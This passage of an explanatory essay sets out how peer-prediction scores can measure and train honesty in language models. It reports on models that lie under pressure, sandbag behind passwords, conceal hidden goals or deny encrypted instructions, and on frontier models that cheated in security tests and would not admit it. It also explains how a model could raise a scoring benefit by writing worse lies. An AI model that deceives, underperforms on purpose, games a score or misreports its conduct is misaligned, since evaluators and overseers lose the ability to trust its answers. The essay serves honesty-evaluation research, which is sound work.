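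Auction researchers face similar problems when they don't know the rules of the auction they are studying. *Online Learning for Measuring Incentive Compatibility in Ad Auctions* (2019) considers a bidder who can only submit bids and see the results. It aims to estimate regret quickly and to measure how certain the estimate is. The paper separates regret for an advertiser whose valuation is known from the worst regret over all possible valuations, which is harder to find. An evaluation of language models could similarly distinguish the questions it happens to contain from the questions on which lying would most benefit the model.

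*A Data-Driven Metric of Incentive Compatibility* (2020) proposes a measure of incentive compatibility that is computed directly from simulations of the auction, without complicated optimisation or a perfectly honest auction for comparison. The paper applies it to data from a major ad exchange and a major search engine. Many real ad auctions are not incentive compatible, so a number tells a bidder more than a yes-or-no verdict would and makes it possible to compare different auction rules.

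### When an earlier report changes the rules

The 2020 metric also covers auctions in which bids affect later prices. A seller may use past bids to set a *reserve price*, the lowest price at which it will sell. An honest bid can then be the best choice in the current auction but cost the bidder money in later ones.

*Testing Incentive Compatibility in Display Ad Auctions* takes the point of view of a buyer who suspects this and tests it by changing some bids. The obvious test, adding a fixed amount to each bid, can paradoxically lower the reserve price. Suppose the only buyer bids $3 in 40% of auctions and $1 in the rest. A reserve of $3 earns the seller an average of $1.20 per auction and a reserve of $1 earns $1.00, so the seller chooses $3. If the buyer adds $1 to every bid, a reserve of $4 earns $1.60 and a reserve of $2 earns $2.00, so the seller lowers the reserve to $2.

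The choice of bids to change also matters. The paper finds that even if the buyer changes a random half, the results are inconclusive unless the split matches the groups of auctions for which the seller sets separate reserves. If both halves share one reserve, any change in it affects the honest and altered bids alike.

Peer prediction with language models has a similar complication, because the source's earlier answers in the expert's prompt can affect how much the expert trusts the current one. If the source lies on a random half of the questions, and the earlier answers come from both halves, they will on average reduce the expert's trust in its honest answers as much as in its lies. Like the buyer's random split, the comparison then won't measure the harm from a bad reputation.

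### Asking the same model again

A language model can answer the same question many times without remembering its earlier answers, which people can't do. Robertson (2026), in *Mutual Evaluation and Supervision without Peers*, uses this ability to score a model with no other participants. The paper gives a mathematical basis for a kind of evaluation that Robertson and Koyejo had studied empirically.

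A *critic* decides which answers count as the same. One version of the method then works as follows:

1. Draw a random task and record the model's answer.
2. Give the model the same task again until it repeats that answer, and count the attempts, $m$.
3. Give the model other random tasks until it happens to produce the same answer, and count these attempts too, $n$.
4. Pay $H_{n-1}-H_{m-1}$, where $H_k=1+\tfrac12+\dots+\tfrac1k$ and $H_0=0$.

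If the model repeats its answer on the first attempt at the same task, but needs four attempts on other tasks, it earns 1 + 1/2 + 1/3, or about 1.83. If it gives the same answer to every task, both counts are 1 and it earns zero. Robertson proves that the average payment equals the mutual information between the task and the model's answer, as grouped by the critic.

An answer can carry more information about the task than comparing it with a peer's answer reveals. Suppose the right answer is equally likely to be "yes" or "no", and a model is right 90% of the time. Its answer carries 0.37 nats of information about the right answer. Comparing it with another answer of the same accuracy captures only 0.22 nats, because the second answer may also be wrong.

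The method compares several answers from one model, all produced by the same policy, so it does not measure the gain from honesty. Measuring that gain would require running the method once with honest answers and once with deceptive ones, then subtracting the second score from the first. The difference could well be zero, because a model that always reports the opposite of what it believes also earns 0.37, the same as an honest model. The two would also score the same under other payments based on mutual information.

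It also depends on grouping answers sensibly. Step 3 takes as many attempts on average as there are groups, so if only identical wording counted as a match, a 400-word answer might never recur in practice. The critic has to group answers with the same content, and a bad grouping loses information. Robertson calls this loss regret too, but it comes from the critic choosing a poor rule, not from the model being honest.

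### Two costs of a lie

Robertson's analysis of the critic also helps explain what the counterfactual benefit measures. Suppose a critic has chosen the best rule for honest reports and keeps it when a participant starts to misreport. Robertson shows that the resulting drop in payoff is the sum of two losses. One is the loss of information that the misreport destroyed, which no critic could recover. The other comes from using a rule that no longer suits the reports, which a critic could avoid by adapting to them.

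We can split Dana's benefit in the same way, with the expert in place of the critic. The expert trusts her, and the target is honest and right 90% of the time.

| What Dana does instead of being honest | Information destroyed | Cost of the expert's misplaced trust | Benefit of honesty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tosses a coin | 0.288 | 0.365 | 0.653 |
| Reports the opposite of what she believes | 0 | 1.307 | 1.307 |

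Dana's penalty for reversing her answers is twice her penalty for tossing a coin, even though the expert could still learn everything she knows from the reversed answers. The whole penalty for reversing depends on the expert continuing to trust her. An evaluator can roughly estimate the effect of this trust by comparing the benefit of honest reporting when the expert's prompt contains honest earlier answers with the benefit when it contains deceptive ones.

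## When can an evaluator use the counterfactual benefit?

An evaluator needs both an honest and a deceptive answer from the same participant to calculate the counterfactual benefit. In an experiment both are easy to get, because the experimenter can usually prompt a model to write either one. Outside experiments, an evaluator typically has one answer and doesn't know whether it is honest. The benefit therefore works well for testing a scoring rule and can help an evaluator choose between two answers, but it is hard to use for catching a dishonest model.

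### Testing whether a scoring rule rewards honesty

To audit a scoring rule, the evaluator has some models answer a set of questions both honestly and deceptively, and averages the counterfactual benefit. Qiu and colleagues tested experts with 135 million to 7 billion parameters this way.

An evaluator can also use an audit to choose the expert. Qiu and colleagues suggest trying several models on a small set of questions with known answers and keeping the one that works best. With the counterfactual benefit, an evaluator could compare experts on questions that nobody can answer. But the two tests may favour different experts. With the 7-billion-parameter expert described earlier, wrong answers scored higher than right ones, but a model may still have scored higher by reporting honestly than it would have by reporting dishonestly.

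A large benefit means only that a model would lose a lot by lying, so an evaluator can't use an audit to judge how honest the models are. Dana gains far more from honesty than Eli does, yet she is the one who lies.

### Choosing between two answers

If a model gives conflicting answers to one question, perhaps under two different prompts, the evaluator can score both against the same stored answers from other participants and guess that the higher-scoring one is honest. This guess is based on the sign of the counterfactual benefit, so the evaluator doesn't have to know in advance which answer is honest.

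The next table shows how often the guess would be right for Dana and Eli, assuming the targets are honest, are right 90% of the time, and make independent mistakes.

| Number of targets | Dana (95% accurate) | Eli (60% accurate) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86% | 58% |
| 3 | 92% | 59% |
| Very many | 95% | 60% |

Adding targets improves the evaluator's guess about which answer is honest only until that guess is right as often as the participant is right about the question. If Eli sincerely believes a wrong answer and lies by giving the right one, his lie will score higher than his honest answer when there are many well-informed targets. The method picks the answer that best fits what the others said, which is the honest one only if the participant agrees with them.

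If one prompt produced all the first answers and another produced all the second ones, even Eli will identify the more honest prompt much more reliably by averaging over questions.

### Asking again for an honest answer

To catch a dishonest model, an evaluator could ask the question again in a way that should produce an honest answer, and see if the score rises. It should rise if the model lied the first time and was honest the second. The score will stay about the same on average if the model was honest both times or lied both times, so an unchanged score doesn't show that the model was honest. A higher score doesn't prove that it lied, either, since the second prompt may have made it work harder.

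One way to get the second answer is to remove the reason to lie. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) puts models under pressure to deceive and asks them about a fact, for example in the role of a campaign staffer talking to a voter. It also asks about the fact neutrally and treats that answer as the model's belief. An evaluator could score both answers by peer prediction, but would first need to know what the pressure was. If a model lies because of a goal it acquired in training, there may be no neutral way to ask.

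According to *The MASK Benchmark*, a forum post on the same research, telling models to always be honest improved their honesty by only about 12%, and they still lied in many cases. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that five leading models cheated in cybersecurity tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, and that most of them would not admit it when asked.

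### Training a model to be honest

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has tested whether training works better than asking. Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, studied Claude models in five situations where they were often dishonest:

- Under pressure to lie in MASK's role-playing questions.
- When a multiple-choice question implied that the user wanted to cause harm, which led the model to choose wrong answers.
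- After training to follow encrypted instructions and deny knowing about them.
- After training to do mathematics like a weaker model unless the prompt contained a password.
- After training to pursue a hidden goal and conceal it.

They then trained the models on prompts that encouraged deception, paired with honest replies. None of this data came from the five test situations, because the method had to work where nobody could supply the right answers. On average, the share of honest responses rose from 27% to 52%, and to 65% when they also used a prompt encouraging honesty. If no honest responses became dishonest, the training and prompt together corrected about half of the dishonest ones.

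In three of the situations, the best method made around 80% or more of the responses honest. It did worst on the model with a hidden goal, which is closest to what an evaluator would most like to catch. Training made 36% of that model's responses honest, and prompting made 10% honest.

With that model, an honesty prompt worked about as well when the model was asked four times and the attempt counted as a success if any reply was honest. Asking four times helps if someone can recognise the honest reply. Peer prediction scores might identify it, but keeping the highest of four noisy scores would make even an honest model appear to improve.

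The retrained model may also differ from the original in other ways. Wang and colleagues tried training on unrelated material, such as computer code and web text, to check whether any extra training would stop a model from lying. The honesty data clearly worked better. But their test measured honesty directly, whereas a peer prediction score would also reflect changes in knowledge or style.

### Using another model as a stand-in

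MisleadLM is a language model that learned to mislead during ordinary training on human feedback. Other researchers had made it from Llama 2 7B, so Qiu and colleagues used the original Llama 2 7B as a stand-in for an honest version. They tested both in a group that also included models from other families. As with prompted deception, the raw scores predicted honesty better when the expert was weaker.

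This is more realistic than telling a model to lie, but MisleadLM's training may also have changed its accuracy, its style or the length of its answers. Replacing MisleadLM's answers with Llama 2's and rescoring them against the same targets would not remove these differences. If $S_M$ is the suspect model's actual score, $S_H$ the score its own honest answers would get and $S_L$ the stand-in's score, then

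$$S_L-S_M=(S_H-S_M)+(S_L-S_H)$$

The first bracket is the gain from honesty that the evaluator wants to measure. The second is the error from using a different model, and it can easily be larger. The table shows what would happen if honest stand-ins replaced Dana, with one honest target who is right 90% of the time.

| Source of the "honest" answers | Apparent gain if Dana lies on 15% of questions | Apparent gain if Dana never lies |
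|---|---|---|
| Dana herself | 0.20 | 0 |
| Stand-in, 99% accurate | 0.26 | 0.06 |
| Stand-in, 76% accurate | 0 | −0.20 |
| Stand-in, 60% accurate | −0.08 | −0.28 |

If the stand-in has slightly more information than Dana, she will look dishonest even if she never lies, and if it has much less, her lies will seem to benefit her.

A better stand-in for MisleadLM might be a copy of Llama 2 that went through the same training with feedback from people who could check its answers. It would probably share many of the training's side effects without having learned to mislead. But someone would have to train that copy, and an outside evaluator rarely has the means to do so.

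### What the honesty label records

Even when both answers are available, the label "honest" may not mean what the evaluator wants. In most of the experiments by Qiu and colleagues, it refers to the instructions a model received. A model told to be honest may not say what it believes, and what it believes may be false. In this example, the right answer is C.

| Instruction | Model believes | Model says | Honesty label | Contradicts its belief? |
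|---|---|---|---|---|
| Be honest | B | B | Honest | No |
| Be honest | C | B | Honest | Yes |
| Deceive | C | C | Deceptive | No |
| Deceive | B | C | Deceptive | Yes |

The second case could occur if a model flatters a user who prefers B, and the third if it fails to follow the instruction to deceive. Such cases reduce the measured benefit. Suppose Dana really believes 20% of her "deceptive" answers and doesn't believe 5% of her "honest" ones. Her measured benefit falls by a quarter, from 1.31 to 0.98.

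Researchers also disagree about what counts as a lie. Ren and colleagues define a lie as a statement that contradicts the speaker's belief and is meant to make someone else believe it. Wang and colleagues require only that the statement contradict the speaker's belief. By their definition, a model that answers "Toronto" when asked to name the wrong capital of France has lied, although it probably didn't mean to fool anyone. The models that Qiu and colleagues prompted to lie were told to be convincing, but they were still following instructions.

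Models trained to lie raise a different problem, because they may no longer believe the truth. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) found that such models often don't verifiably believe the opposite of what they say. The researchers built 13 models whose hidden beliefs they could confirm from the models' written reasoning. Lie detectors based on a model's internal activity or its probabilities did much worse on these models than on models prompted to lie. Another model that read the written reasoning still detected lies well, partly because the researchers had selected for beliefs that were visible there. The paper also reports labelling errors in a test where questions imply harmful intent, a design that Wang and colleagues adapted.

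Wang and colleagues had similar doubts about their password-locked model. To see if it recognised its own mistakes, they had it write the user's next message after a solution. The simulated user found fault with 77% of the wrong solutions, but also with 40% of the correct ones. The model seems to have had some idea that its wrong answers were wrong, though this is weak evidence of what it believed about any one of them.

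### Honesty and accuracy on the MASK benchmark

MASK directly measures whether a model contradicts its beliefs. Each of its roughly 1,500 examples concerns a checkable fact. To check that the model has a stable belief, Ren and colleagues ask the neutral question three times, and they add two further questions for yes/no facts. Another model then identifies the answer each reply gives. *Honesty* compares the model's answer under pressure with its belief, and *accuracy* compares its belief with the truth.

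Across 27 models, the amount of computation used in training had a rank correlation of 0.87 with accuracy and −0.60 with honesty. According to the forum post, other ways of measuring honesty gave weaker correlations, so the researchers were confident only that honesty didn't improve with scale. Peer prediction's raw scores tend to rise with model size, so a model could easily have a high score and a poor record on honesty.

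The leaderboard on Scale Labs' *MASK* page uses 500 private examples, and its honesty scores range from 42.40% to 96.28%. Llama 3.1 405B, which tended to outscore the smaller Llama models in peer prediction, has an honesty score of 61.40%. The top score is barely above the 96.13% that Scale AI's *MASK* page showed in September 2025. Scale Labs' current overview of benchmarks includes this year's models on other tests but omits MASK, so the leaderboard may not cover the newest models.

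MASK counts a response as a lie only if it contradicts a stable belief, so evasive replies and cases with no clear belief raise the score. According to Scale Labs, these make up about 25 to 35% of responses, depending on the model. If that range holds for the top model, which scored 96%, it stated its belief in only about 61 to 71% of cases.

### Why training favours the counterfactual view

Training on a reward makes a model's better-paid answers more likely and its worse-paid ones less likely. Suppose a training step moves a small amount of probability $\delta$ from a model's deceptive answer to its honest one. Its expected reward then changes by

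$$\delta\,S(A^H)-\delta\,S(A^D)=\delta B$$

where $B$ is the counterfactual benefit. How the model ranks against others doesn't matter. Training on raw scores would push both Dana and Eli towards honesty, and would push Dana much harder, even though she already outranks him.

The benefit would be a bad reward, because a model could increase it by writing worse lies. In the earlier round with made-up probabilities, the lie lowered the expert's probability for the target's answer to 0.10. If the lie had lowered that probability to 0.01, the benefit would have risen from 1.79 to 4.09 without any improvement in the honest answer. An evaluator can use the benefit to check a scoring rule and then train on the raw score.

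Qiu and colleagues tried such training on Llama 3.1 8B. They first made the model deceptive by training it on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. To repair the model, they collected answers from four copies of the original, one of which they had told to deceive. An expert with 135 million parameters scored the answers, and the researchers paired high-scoring answers with low-scoring ones. They then trained the deceptive model on 120,000 of these pairs with *direct preference optimisation*, which makes the preferred answer in each pair more likely relative to the other.

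The model regained most of the accuracy it had lost. It did better than models trained on pairs ranked by an LLM judge, even when the judge had 7 billion parameters. The same training made little difference to a Llama model that had not been made deceptive.

Each pair contained answers from different participants, and ranking these is risky when some participants know more than others. Here, all four participants were copies of one model, so differences in knowledge largely cancelled out, as they do in the counterfactual benefit. The targets still differed slightly, so in the simple model of a group with liars, the gap in raw scores fell between the benefits for the two switches.

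Only one of the four copies lied, so many pairs could also have contained two honest answers. If the scores were unrelated to honesty, the liar would have scored highest or lowest on only half of the questions. A model can still learn from pairs of honest answers to prefer correct or clearer ones, so the gain in accuracy may not come entirely from honesty.

Qiu and colleagues measured accuracy rather than whether the model contradicted its beliefs. Since the original model had known many of the answers, the recovery suggests that the model went back to reporting them. The models trained with a judge received similar training but recovered less, so it is unlikely that just any extra training would have had the same effect.

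They take the result as evidence that the score remains reliable under optimisation. But they ranked the pairs before training, so the model never received scores for its new answers and could not learn which lies the expert would reward. Scoring new answers throughout training would be a harder test.

### Which quantity to use

The raw score is the right quantity for ranking participants by how informative their answers are. Differences in knowledge made it a poor guide to whether Dana or Eli was more honest, but here they are part of what the evaluator wants to measure. Qiu and colleagues found that when one Llama model outscored another in a subject, it also tended to be more accurate in that subject.

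They also recommend the score for checking whether a new version of a model is better or only more deceptive. The score isn't enough on its own, because a better-informed version could lie more and still outrank its honest predecessor, as Dana outranks Eli.

| Question | What to use | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Whose answers are most informative? | Raw score | The same questions and experts, with mostly honest participants |
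| Does a scoring rule reward honesty? | Average counterfactual benefit | Honest and deceptive answers from the same models |
| Which of a model's two answers is honest? | The higher raw score against the same targets | Honest targets and a well-informed model |
| Is a model lying in the field? | Change in raw score when the model gives an answer meant to be honest | A reliable way to get an honest answer |
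| Which answers should training reward? | Raw scores of answers from the same model | Mostly honest targets |
| Does a model contradict its beliefs? | A test such as MASK | A way to establish what it believes |
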